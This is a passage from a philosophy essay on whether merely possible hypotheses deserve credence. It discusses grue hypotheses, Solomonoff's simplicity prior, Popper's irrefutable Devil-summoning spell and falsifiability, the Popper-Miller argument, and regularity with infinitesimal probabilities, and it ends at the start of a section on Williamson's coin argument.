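All of these hypotheses are logically possible, and they are also epistemically possible if that means only that nothing we know contradicts them. But they cannot all have an appreciable credence. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses sum to at most 1, so at most n of them can each have a probability of 1/n or more.

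Suppose that n + 1 mutually exclusive hypotheses each had a probability of at least 1/n. Because no two of them can be true together, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities:

P(H1 or H2 or … or Hn+1) ≥ (n + 1) × 1/n = 1 + 1/n

No probability can exceed 1, so there cannot be n + 1 such hypotheses.

At most 100 grue hypotheses, then, can have a credence of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a credence of one in a million or more. Since there are infinitely many, all but a finite number fall below any threshold above zero. This refutes the version of the argument from possibility that gives every unrefuted hypothesis some minimum credence. If the minimum were one in a thousand, for example, the credences of 1,001 mutually exclusive hypotheses would add up to more than 1, which is incoherent. One grue hypothesis for each year from 2050 to 3050 is enough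 to reach that number.

The result does not show which hypotheses are improbable, so a person could coherently have a credence of 0.9 in the 2050 hypothesis and divide the remaining 0.1 among everything else. It also applies to each hypothesis separately and not to the whole family. The credence that emeralds will be blue from *some* date is the sum of the credences for all the dates, and that sum could be large. Finally, the result does not apply to hypotheses that can be true together, so it does not rule out believing in ghosts, telepathy and sea monsters all at once. It applies to claims about them only when those claims are specific enough to compete, such as that the attic ghost is a monk, a drowned sailor or a former owner of the house.

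The proof also shows that we cannot give every date the same credence above zero, because the credences of enough dates would add up to more than 1. The principle of indifference could spread credence evenly over a finite set of possible histories of sunrises, but it cannot do the same over an infinite list of dates. Credence has to fall somewhere along the list, so we need some reason for it to fall in one place and not another.

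### Credence that halves with every extra bit

A common proposal is to give less credence to hypotheses that take longer to state. The proof partly supports this. A language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many sentences up to any given length, so an infinite list of exclusive rivals must include arbitrarily long ones. Only finitely many of them can have a credence above one in a million, so past some length every rival must have a credence of one in a million or less. But the proof does not establish what that length is, and below it a longer hypothesis can still have more credence than a shorter one.

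The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a definite rule in 1964. He imagined a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and supposed that someone feeds it random bits by tossing a fair coin. A given program of 10 bits then comes up with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, because each bit has an even chance of being the right one. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the probability that the machine, fed in this way, prints a sequence that begins with it:

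P(sequence) = sum of 2^(−length) over the minimal programs that print it

A program is minimal if no shorter initial part of it would print the same sequence. Several programs may print a given sequence, and each adds to its credence, but the shortest adds the most. As a rough rule, then, credence halves with each extra bit in the shortest program.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates the idea with two Python programs. The first prints 0 forever and takes two lines. The second prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, and takes six. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, the first program corresponds to "all emeralds are green" and the second to a grue hypothesis.

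Suppose, to have some numbers, that the shortest program for the green hypothesis has 10 bits and the shortest program for the 2050 hypothesis has 30. Their prior credences are in the ratio

2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻³⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The green hypothesis is about a million times as probable as the 2050 hypothesis. The record of emeralds does not change this ratio, so the low credence in the 2050 hypothesis comes entirely from the prior.

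The grue hypotheses together have much more credence than any one of them. Twenty extra bits are enough to pick out one day from 1,048,576, or about 2,870 years. If every day in that period has its own 30-bit grue hypothesis, their credences add up to 2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, which equals the credence in green. A real program would also need instructions for switching colours. If these took another 10 bits, the family as a whole would have 1/1,024 of the credence in green. On this prior, a switch on a named day is extremely improbable, but a switch at some time or other is improbable only to the extent that switching is complicated to state.

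In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argue that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem of inductive inference. They describe the prior as combining Occam's preference for simplicity with a principle credited to Epicurus, to keep every theory consistent with the observations. Under this prior, the person who argues from possibility is therefore partly right, because every unrefuted hypothesis that a program can express gets some credence, though for nearly all of them it is far too small to notice.

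### Languages in which "green" is the complicated word

The definition of grue mentions a date and the word "green" does not, which makes grue look like the more complicated idea. Goodman anticipated this reply. He defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if somebody examines them before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could use them to define our words:

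| Word to define | If examined before 2050 | If not examined before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

For those speakers, "green" is the word with a date in its definition. In their language, the program for "all emeralds are grue" might take 10 bits and the program for "all emeralds are green" 30, which would favour grue by a million to one. Neth makes the same point about universal Turing machines. A sequence of only 0s is simplest on a "natural" machine, but a sequence of some 0s followed by 1s is simpler on a "gruesome" one.

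Language comes in through the choice of machine and also through the choice of what the 0s and 1s stand for, a worry that Neth raises and sets aside. If 0 means "grue" and 1 means "bleen", today's record is still all 0s. Even a natural machine will then predict another 0 for the first emerald of 2050, which means a blue emerald.

One objection is that the two languages are symmetrical only if they describe nothing but emeralds. Colour is connected with wavelengths of light and the chemistry of the stone, so a physics that used grue would need dates in many of its other laws too. A defender of grue can restore the symmetry by translating all of science, including every instrument reading and chemical property, but then it becomes unclear what speakers of the two languages disagree about.

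Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word that applies to the same things, to make predictions about new cases. If two conflicting hypotheses both have supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, the one whose words are better entrenched overrides the other. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has almost none, so we should predict green emeralds. New words can inherit entrenchment from the words they derive from, which leaves some room for new scientific terms.

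Entrenchment describes how people choose between hypotheses, and Goodman thought that nothing more was available. On his view, rules of inference and judgements about particular inferences justify one another through mutual adjustment, in deduction as well as induction. His position is close to Hume's, but it relies on habits of speech rather than habits of expectation. It also implies that a community with a long history of predicting grueness would be equally justified in expecting blue emeralds. And entrenchment only ranks hypotheses, without assigning the probabilities we would need to say how improbable a grue hypothesis is.

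### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem gives defenders of Solomonoff's prior a partial answer to Goodman. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program. So, for any sequence, the shortest program on one machine is longer than the shortest program on another by at most the length of the translator. In the example above, a 20-bit translator would be enough to account for the difference between the two languages.

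This limits how many bad predictions someone with a gruesome machine can make. Suppose that all emeralds are green, and that this person starts with a credence of 2⁻³⁰ in that hypothesis. The hypothesis gives every green emerald a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the person's credence in it at least doubles whenever they see a green emerald after giving green a probability of one half or less. Credence cannot exceed 1, so they can make at most 30 mistakes of this size, however many emeralds they see. Solomonoff proved a general bound of this kind in 1978.

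The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because nothing limits the length of the translator. If the machine favours grue-like hypotheses strongly enough, the bound might be a billion mistakes. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, notes that a suitable choice of machine can make any finite sequence arbitrarily simple, and finds no principled way to pick out the most natural machine. Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for some time, but later accepted the choice as a subjective part of a person's prior information.

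Our record of emeralds is finite, so a theorem about the long run guarantees nothing about it. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run agreement has some value, but observes that it gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

Sterkenburg also examines whether the convergence result justifies a preference for simplicity, on the grounds that Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences and reliably converge on the truth. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2013 that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly those that start with some credence in every hypothesis of a certain computable kind and update by Bayes' rule. (Strictly, an algorithm must be able to approach each hypothesis's probabilities from below, and the prior must meet the same condition.) They converge because the true hypothesis is among those they give some credence. Any prior that gives it a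 credence above zero would converge too, including one that gives many grue hypotheses more credence than green. The argument therefore shows only that predictors which assume a computable world are reliable if the world is computable.

### Priors that a computer could use

No algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, since none can find the shortest program for every sequence. Defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence.

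Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that any prior a computer can calculate gives zero credence to some sequence that a computer can generate. Suppose that whenever the prior gives the next emerald a probability of one half or more of being green, the emerald is blue, and otherwise it is green. A program can generate this sequence because it only has to calculate the prior and apply this rule. The prior never gives the actual colour a probability above one half, so it gives the first n colours a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. That shrinks to zero as n grows, so the prior gives the whole sequence zero credence. Whether a credence of zero is ever acceptable is a separate question, raised by the coin that lands heads for ever.

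Every computable prior therefore has a blind spot, and two approximations to Solomonoff's prior may have different ones. The convergence theorem requires each prior to leave open every possibility that the other leaves open. Neth uses a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that when this condition fails, at least one of two people with these priors must give some probability to their ending up in complete disagreement while seeing the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to share their blind spots would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to exclude none. Neth also considers the reply that a person's real credences are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. He doubts that any physical reasoner could hold credences that no computer could calculate.

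Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Solomonoff induction had "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) quotes this and disagrees, taking up Neth's dilemma and adding a further difficulty. For any prediction method that a computer can run, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. This includes a method that predicts blue emeralds from 2050. So the advice to approximate the prior rules out no such method, and neither does the advice to weigh hypotheses by their simplicity, unless we also specify which ways of measuring length are legitimate.

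One way to choose a measure of simplicity is to see which has suited the world so far. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues on neural networks that learn simple yes-or-no functions. Networks with randomly set parameters favoured functions that a standard data-compression method can shorten, and the probability of a function fell as it became harder to compress, much as Solomonoff's formula would suggest. If real data are also simple by that measure, this would help to explain why such networks learn well. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may matter, but thinks it identifies one particular bias and leaves open where that bias works and where it fails. The finding is also a reason from experience, perhaps a good one, but a gruesome measure that differs from the usual one only after 2050 would have suited the world equally well up to now.

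Someone who wants to give weight to the 2050 hypothesis can therefore choose a language in which it is short, and no theorem forbids this. But every language has a limited number of short descriptions, since there are only 1,024 strings of 10 bits. A word for things that switch in 2050 does not shorten the hypothesis of a switch in 2051 or 2052. Defenders of those dates would need different languages, and no single language could make all the dates probable. The defender of 2050 needs a reason to prefer that language, and the reason cannot be that nobody has refuted the hypothesis, because nobody has refuted the hypotheses about other dates either.

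## The spell that summons the Devil: Popper's irrefutable statement with probability one

A grue hypothesis with a fixed date is refutable, and a simplicity prior makes it improbable. In contrast, the philosopher Karl Popper invented a claim that no observation could refute, and one well-known way of assigning probabilities gives it probability one.

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) considers the claim that there is a sequence of Latin couplets such that, if someone recites it in the right manner at the right time and place, the Devil immediately appears. He defines the Devil as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof", so that witnesses could recognize him.

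Popper was arguing with the logical positivists, who held that scientific statements are those that experience can verify, or at least confirm. The claim about the spell meets that standard, because one successful recitation would verify it. Some of his positivist friends told him that the claim was empirical but false. Popper also believed it was false, but he asked what empirical grounds they could have for saying so.

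A failed recitation rules out only one combination of verse, manner, time and place. There are infinitely many possible verses, since there is no longest poem, and any of them might work only at a particular time or place. Narrower claims are easy to refute. "This couplet, read aloud in this room at noon today, will summon the Devil" is false if he does not appear. Popper's claim is irrefutable because it has no such limits.

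So the spell is possible, both logically and by the entailment standard. Whether it deserves any weight, meaning credence, depends on the prior.

### How a large universe makes the spell probable

Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, tried to construct a logic of induction in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He gave each hypothesis a degree of confirmation based on the evidence. This degree obeys the rules of probability and depends on the language used to describe the world. Popper pointed out that on Carnap's measure, a claim that something exists somewhere has probability 1 if the universe is infinite, and very nearly 1 if it is large but finite.

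The simplest version of the calculation treats places as independent. Suppose that a recitation has some chance p of being followed by the Devil in each of N places. The chance that it fails in all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p be one in a trillion trillion, or 10⁻²⁴. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with 10²³ places, 63% with 10²⁴, and 99.995% with 10²⁵. For any p above zero, the probability approaches one as N grows without limit.

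Once the probability is one, no evidence can lower it, and the probability that no spell works stays at zero. Failed searches for unicorns reduced the odds that unicorns exist, but on this measure a million failed recitations would leave the existence of a working spell as certain as before.

Popper also wrote a formula using only terms such as "is in position", "can put" and "thinks". It asserts that there is a being who is everywhere, can put anything anywhere, and thinks everything that is true and nothing else. If those terms count as empirical, this claim has a probability of one too. Popper remarked that it would then be better confirmed than any scientific theory.

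Carnap's own measure does not treat places as independent. Much like Laplace's rule, it makes failure in one place more probable given failures elsewhere. The probability that every recitation fails therefore shrinks more slowly, but it still approaches zero as the number of recitations grows. With Laplace's prior, it is 1/(N + 1) for N recitations.

The effect disappears if some credence goes to the hypothesis that no spell works anywhere, just as Jeffreys gave some to the law that the sun always rises. Suppose this credence is c, and the rest goes to the hypothesis that each place has an independent chance p. Then

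P(at least one success) = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

If c is 0.99, this probability never exceeds 0.01, even in an infinite universe. The formula for independent chances no longer applies to the person's overall credences, because if magic does not work, it fails everywhere. A success in one place would therefore greatly raise the chance of success in others.

Failed recitations can now count against the spell as well. If the rival hypothesis gives each recitation a one in a thousand chance of working, then 5,000 failures reduce its odds by a factor of about 150. If it gives each a chance of 10⁻²⁴, people could never observe enough failures to make much difference, and only the prior keeps the credence low.

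As Popper words the claim, the Devil only has to appear after the verse, and the verse need not cause him to appear. Someone who is certain that magic does not work might still think that, in an infinite universe, a horned creature will eventually form by chance just as somebody finishes a couplet. That person should have a high credence in Popper's claim. But this gives them no reason to expect anything from reciting Latin, because the claim is only that the Devil appears somewhere, and the chance in any given place is still p.

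### Falsifiability as the mark of science

Popper took the example to show that neither verifiability nor high probability makes a claim scientific. He proposed falsifiability as the criterion instead, and did not try to correct the prior. A theory is scientific if it makes assertions that could clash with observation, and scientists test it by trying to produce such clashes.

This makes the claim that such a spell exists unscientific, but its negation, "No verse summons the Devil", is scientific because a single success would refute it. Popper noted that the most important laws have this form. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. Building one would refute that, but no search could refute the claim that such a machine exists somewhere.

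The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's favourite contrast, between Einstein's general relativity and psychoanalysis. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how far starlight shifted as it passed the sun during an eclipse. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different shifts, so the result was bound to count against at least one of them. Popper argued that psychoanalysis took no such risk. A psychoanalyst can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it is acting on a repressed desire, and that another man who dives in to save the child has sublimated the same desire.

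A believer in a particular spell can also avoid refutation by making excuses, such as that the reciter stressed the wrong syllable. Popper objected to such excuses when they lead to no new prediction, and called them ad hoc. He accepted the one astronomers made when the orbit of Uranus disagreed with Newton's theory. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. The excuse about the syllable is also acceptable if the believer says which syllable and tries again.

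Popper did not mean falsifiability to be a test of meaning or truth. He thought the claim about the spell was meaningful, and that myths had often grown into science, as when Copernicus drew on a Neo-Platonic worship of the sun. Calling the claim "metaphysical", his term for untestable claims, did not show that it was false, but he could still reject it on grounds other than observation.

### Zero probability for laws, and corroboration in its place

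In an infinite universe, the calculation that gives the spell a probability of one also gives every universal law a probability of zero, including the law "No verse summons the Devil". Carnap had shown that all universal laws have zero confirmation in such a universe, and Popper agreed that all theories have the same probability, "namely zero". *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, and that Popper used this as an argument against basing induction on probability.

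Carnap tried to lessen the problem by measuring the reliability of a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to it. Popper objected that a law can score well on this measure even after observation has refuted it. One black swan in a flock with 1,000 white ones refutes "all swans are white", but the next swan is still very likely to be white. By the same measure, "all tossed pennies show heads" would score one half.

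The rules of probability do not require a credence of zero in a law, as Jeffreys's prior showed in the sunrise case. Such a credence is also extreme, because it means being certain that the law has an exception somewhere. For the law about Latin verses, it means being certain that the spell exists.

Popper could accept the zero because he did not think probability measures how reasonable it is to accept a theory. A Bayesian who thinks it does has to reject the prior instead. Both avoid believing in the spell, so the example does not show which of them is right, but it does rule out combining this prior with the view that probability is credence.

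Popper had another argument that science should not aim for high probability. The more a theory says, the more ways it can be wrong. "It will rain tomorrow" is more probable than "it will rain tomorrow between two and three o'clock", and a tautology is the most probable statement of all. Scientists value theories that say a lot, and such theories are improbable. Someone who always chose the most probable hypothesis would always choose the one that went least beyond the evidence.

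This shows that probability is not the only thing scientists want from a theory, but they could still prefer the more probable of two equally informative theories.

In place of probability, Popper proposed degrees of corroboration, which measure how well a theory has stood up to severe tests. A test is severe if the theory predicts a result that would otherwise be improbable. Popper offered this formula for a hypothesis H and a test result E:

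C(H, E) = (P(E | H) − P(E)) / (P(E | H) − P(H and E) + P(E))

If a law H entails the result E, then P(E | H) is 1, and Popper's version of the probability rules allows this even when the law has a probability of zero. The formula then reduces to (1 − P(E)) / (1 + P(E)), which is close to 1 when the result was very improbable. The table applies the formula to the spell and to a law of probability zero.

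| Hypothesis | Evidence | Probability | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some spell summons the Devil | Any result | 1 | 0 |
| A universal law | It predicts a result that had a probability of 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A universal law | It predicts a result that had a probability of 1/100 | 0 | 0.98 |
| A universal law | Its prediction fails | 0 | −1 |

The spell scores zero because a claim that is certain cannot make any result more probable. Popper's ranking therefore reverses Carnap's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Peter Urbach with the objection that if every law has a probability of zero, Popper cannot explain why a corroborated theory is a better choice than a refuted one. The table bears on this objection because the two theories have equal probabilities but very different degrees of corroboration.

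Popper did not think any formula could fully capture corroboration, because corroboration depends on whether the testers were ingenious and sincerely tried to refute the theory.

### How to judge a theory that nobody can refute

If Popper rejected the spell without evidence against it, he needed other grounds. He had discussed such grounds in section 2 of chapter 8, where he listed five philosophical theories that he thought were irrefutable and false. One was determinism, the theory that the present state of the world fixes its future down to the smallest detail. Another was idealism, which he summarised as "the world is my dream".

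Popper first argued against the idea that an irrefutable theory must be true. Determinism is irrefutable, because if we fail to predict what a person will do, a determinist can say that we did not know enough about that person. Indeterminism is irrefutable too. The two theories contradict each other, so at least one irrefutable theory is false.

This argument also works against the weaker conclusion that irrefutability justifies a credence above one half. Determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable, so each would have a credence above one half, and the two would add up to more than 1. Irrefutability could justify a credence of at most one half in each, and there is no reason to think it justifies even that.

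Popper then considered a similar claim, that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can try every formula, so the claim is irrefutable. Popper still called the conjecture that there is no such formula "much more reasonable", because everything we know about diseases counts against the claim.

Popper thought that a theory asserted without a link to any problem leaves nothing to discuss, whether it is Newton's equations or a metaphysical theory. If a theory is an attempt to solve a problem, however, we can ask whether it succeeds, whether it does better than its rivals, whether it merely moves the problem elsewhere, and whether it contradicts theories we need for other purposes. Popper applied this method to Hume, who reluctantly became an idealist because he assumed that all knowledge comes down to sense impressions. Someone who finds a better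 theory of learning can drop that assumption, and with it Hume's reason for idealism, without refuting idealism.

The spell does badly by these standards. It explains no puzzling observation, and it raises new questions about how sounds could make the Devil appear. A claim can be useless to inquirers and still be true, and Popper's questions do not yield a probability. But the spell's defender wants the claim to be given weight, and the only reason offered is that nobody can refute it.

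Popper's remark about diseases does rely on past experience. He would say that our theories of disease are conjectures that have survived testing, and that anyone who accepts them can *deduce* that no formula cures everything. This is consistent, but it leaves open why we should rely on theories merely because they have survived tests.

### Evidence that two hypotheses share

Popper also argued that Bayesians cannot explain learning from experience. Masrani's *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) gives a short version of the argument. It compares the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. Both entail that every swan in Austria is white, so seeing white swans there leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as seeing green emeralds does for green and grue. Popper called this result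 "shattering".

The mathematics is correct, but evidence can still eliminate other rivals, as finding a spring in the clock eliminated the battery. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1 that all swans are white, 0.001 that swans are violet outside Austria, and 0.899 in hypotheses on which someone in Austria would have seen a coloured swan by now. After many swans have been seen in Austria, all of them white, the credence that all swans are white rises to 99%.

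Masrani concludes that human thinking cannot consist of calculating probabilities, since people can discover general laws. But people don't learn from white Austrian swans alone that swans elsewhere are not violet. They either look at swans elsewhere or already find the violet hypothesis implausible.

Martin and colleagues report that Popper also gave a scientific example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which he thought fitted the evidence available in 1917 equally well. The example is doubtful because Newton's theory had known difficulties with the orbit of Mercury, which Einstein's theory described accurately. If the evidence had been equally good for both, Bayesians and Popperians alike would have had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to decide between them.

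The complaint applies equally to corroboration. Popper's formula gives the same score to any two universal laws that have a probability of zero and entail the same results. "All emeralds are grue" has passed every test that "all emeralds are green" has passed so far.

### The Popper–Miller argument

In 1983 Popper and the British philosopher David Miller went further with *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They joked that such proofs had been falling "dead-born from the Press" since Hume, and added that they both found this one pretty.

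They begin by splitting a hypothesis H into two claims that together are equivalent to it:

H = (H or E) and (H or not-E)

The first claim follows from the evidence E, so learning E makes it certain. Popper and Miller took the second to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. If probabilistic induction exists, they argued, evidence should sometimes raise the probability of this second part. But the change in its probability is always

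P(H or not-E | E) − P(H or not-E) = −(1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H | E))

This is never positive, and it is negative unless E was already certain or makes H certain. "H or not-E" is true whenever E is false, and learning E rules out that possibility. So when evidence raises the probability of H, the whole increase comes from the part of H that follows deductively from the evidence. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive.

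Two swans are enough to test this conclusion. Let H be "both swans are white" and E be "the first swan is white". The table uses two priors from the sunrise case, Laplace's and the one that gives equal credence to every history.

| Claim | Laplace's prior, before and after E | Equal histories, before and after E |
|---|---|---|
| Both swans are white (H) | 1/3 → 2/3 | 1/4 → 1/2 |
| H or E | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 → 1 |
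| H or not-E | 5/6 → 2/3 | 3/4 → 1/2 |
| The second swan is white | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

The theorem holds in both columns, since "H or not-E" becomes less probable in each. But the last row is the one that matters for induction. On Laplace's prior, though not on the other, seeing one white swan makes it more probable that the next will be white. The second swan's colour is part of H and does not follow from E, so on Laplace's prior the evidence does support something beyond itself.

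As Eells reports in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988), Richard Jeffrey denied in 1984 that "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains why most critics agree with him. Many consequences of H, such as "the second swan is white", follow from E and "H or not-E" together but from neither alone. Popper and Miller accepted this in 1987, but replied that it was up to people who believe in induction to find a better account of the part that goes beyond the evidence. That does not seem hard, at least in simple cases like the swans.

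I. J. Good, a British statistician, objected that "H or E" follows from E whatever H is, so even evidence that refutes H supports a "part" of it. Good thought this made the division suspicious. Intellectual Mathematics disputes the objection, since evidence that space is non-Euclidean refutes Euclid's geometry as a whole but not the theorems that do not need the parallel postulate.

Eells objects to the word "deductive". E either entails a claim or does not, but how far E raises the claim's probability depends on how probable the claim was before. In one of his examples, E raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.6, and in another it lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6. The logical relations are the same in both examples, and the probability of "H or not-E" falls by 0.2 in both. So the difference between supporting H and undermining it cannot be purely deductive.

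Michael Redhead pointed out a connection between the Popper-Miller theorem and another puzzle, and *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the two are the same. Evidence can make a claim more probable while making something that the claim entails less probable. Hearing that a neighbour's pet is hairless raises the probability that it is a Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat, but may well lower the probability that it is a cat. In the same way, the first white swan supports H and undermines "H or not-E", which H entails. This is surprising, but it is no reason to doubt that probabilistic support exists.

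### Whether corroboration is a reason to rely on a theory tomorrow

Even if all of Popper's arguments against probability fail, his own method might let us choose theories without induction. Wesley Salmon argued that it cannot guide action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out in 1981 that corroboration concerns only a theory's past performance. Infinitely many untested rivals fit the same past observations but make different predictions about the future. Popper gives no reason to think that the corroborated theory will predict more accurately than any of them.

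An engineer choosing an aeroplane design needs that kind of reason, because every flight so far fits both established aerodynamics and a rival theory in which air will stop supporting wings next week.

Popper hoped to link corroboration with truth. He suggested that a theory which survives severe tests may be closer to the truth than its predecessors, and he defined closeness by comparing a theory's true and false consequences. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that the definition cannot rank two false theories, which was what Popper mainly wanted it to do. Even a better definition would not answer Salmon, since a theory could have been close to the truth about everything up to now and be badly wrong about tomorrow.

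*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) answers with the example of an aeroplane. Engineers should use the best available theories because otherwise there would be an unexplained discrepancy between their design and what those theories imply about the world in which the plane will fly. They keep these theories because they solve problems and withstand criticism. They also test components in wind tunnels and fit a black box so that they can criticise the design if something goes wrong. On this view, Salmon finds the procedure irrational only because he assumes that a choice must be justified, when it need only survive criticism better than the alternatives.

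This explains why the engineer should reject the theory that wings will fail next week. Like the spell, the sudden change it posits solves no problem. But a passenger wants to know whether the plane will stay up. The theory's failure to solve a problem bears on that only if theories that solve problems tend to predict well, which is itself a claim about cases we haven't observed.

Miller accepts that no such assurance is available, and he called it "utterly pointless" to expect falsificationism to justify its own success. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Jonathan Lieberson replied that he was asking for reasons to adopt the method, which is less than proof. A Bayesian can give the passenger such a reason, but it depends on a prior that the laws of aerodynamics probably won't change next week, and Hume would ask where that prior came from.

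## A coin that lands heads for ever: must everything possible have some probability?

Some of the priors in the earlier cases gave zero credence to things that could happen. Laplace's prior gave zero to the sun rising for ever, and Carnap's measure gave zero to every universal law. Many philosophers think such credences are irrational. They accept regularity, the requirement that everything possible receive a credence above zero. If they are right, a hypothesis deserves some weight, in the sense of credence, merely because it is possible. This is the best defence of the fourth step of the argument from possibility.

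### The case for regularity

The best-known reason for regularity is that no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by another number, and zero times anything is zero. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a million that a coin has two heads, and otherwise thinks it is fair. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that it has two heads, so after 20 heads in a row the credence is about 51%. Someone who began with a credence of zero will still think the coin is fair after a million heads.

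The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving a small probability even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because if we gave it zero, astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change our minds. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley made an exception only for statements that are logically true or false.

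The second reason concerns betting. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a 2018 post, gives an example. If a person's credence in a claim is zero, then £0 is a fair price for a bet on it. So the person may sell for £0 a bet that obliges them to pay £1 if the claim is true. They cannot gain from this and might lose. In 1955 Abner Shimony argued that people need regular credences to avoid such bets, and John Kemeny argued that regular credences are enough to avoid them.

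The American philosopher David Lewis gave a further reason for regularity. A person might learn any proposition that is true in some possible world, but the usual formula for updating on it divides by its prior probability, which is impossible if that probability is zero. Lewis also held that "nothing with zero chance ever happens". Other defenders of regularity include Carnap, Harold Jeffreys, Robert Stalnaker and Brian Skyrms.

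### No ordinary number is small enough

Suppose that a coin is certainly fair and that somebody will toss it for ever. It could land heads every time. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of heads requires this for every n, so its probability can be no greater than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If probabilities are real numbers, it must be zero.

Every infinite sequence of results, including all heads, has the same probability of zero, yet the coin must produce one of them. Wenmackers (2024) observes in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures* that an infinitely long future will typically have a prior probability of zero even though it could become actual.

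We could give every grue hypothesis some credence, because we can list their dates and let credence halve from each date to the next. But Georg Cantor proved that nobody can list all the infinite sequences of heads and tails. For any whole number n, at most n rival sequences can each have a credence of 1/n or more, so the sequences with any ordinary credence above zero can be listed, and all the others get zero.

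Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives two more examples. One is a dart that might land exactly on the vertical line through the middle of the board. The other is the hypothesis that a physical constant has one exact value, out of a continuous range that no measurement has excluded.

### Infinitesimal credences

Skyrms and Lewis both suggested in 1980 that credences could be infinitesimal. A positive infinitesimal is a number above zero that is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had proved that the ordinary numbers can be extended to a larger system, the hyperreal numbers, which includes infinitesimals and follows the same rules of arithmetic.

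In *Non-Archimedean Probability*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011) developed a theory of probability that uses infinitesimals and gives zero only to the event that contains no outcomes. They illustrate the need for it with a fair lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. Like the grue dates, the tickets cannot all have the same ordinary probability above zero. If each had zero, the standard rule for adding up an infinite list of probabilities would give the whole lottery a probability of zero, although one ticket is sure to win.

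Their theory replaces the standard rule. It first calculates, by simple arithmetic, an event's probability given that the outcome lies in some finite set. It then combines these results for all the finite sets using a new kind of limit, which can be infinitesimal. In a fair lottery, every ticket then has the same infinitesimal probability. Likewise, every infinite sequence of tosses can have the same infinitesimal probability, including the endless run of heads.

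### Williamson's argument

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals cannot preserve regularity for the coin. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.

1. A happens just when the first toss lands heads and B happens too. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(B).
2. A and B are events of the same kind. Each is an endless run of heads, at one toss a second, with the same coin. B merely starts a second later.
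3. Events of the same kind have the same probability, so P(A) = P(B). Call this probability x.
4. From lines 1 and 3, x = x/2.
5. So x = 0.

Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic as ordinary numbers, so line 5 follows whether x is ordinary or infinitesimal. The endless run of heads is therefore possible but has a probability of exactly zero.

Williamson's second version addresses the objection that B is part of a longer series and A is not. It adds another fair coin, whose first toss happens at the same moment as the first coin's second toss. Let C be the event that the second coin always lands heads. C should be as probable as A, because it should not matter when the tossing starts. C should also be as probable as B, because the two runs happen at the same times. So A and B are equally probable.

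### One sequence or two

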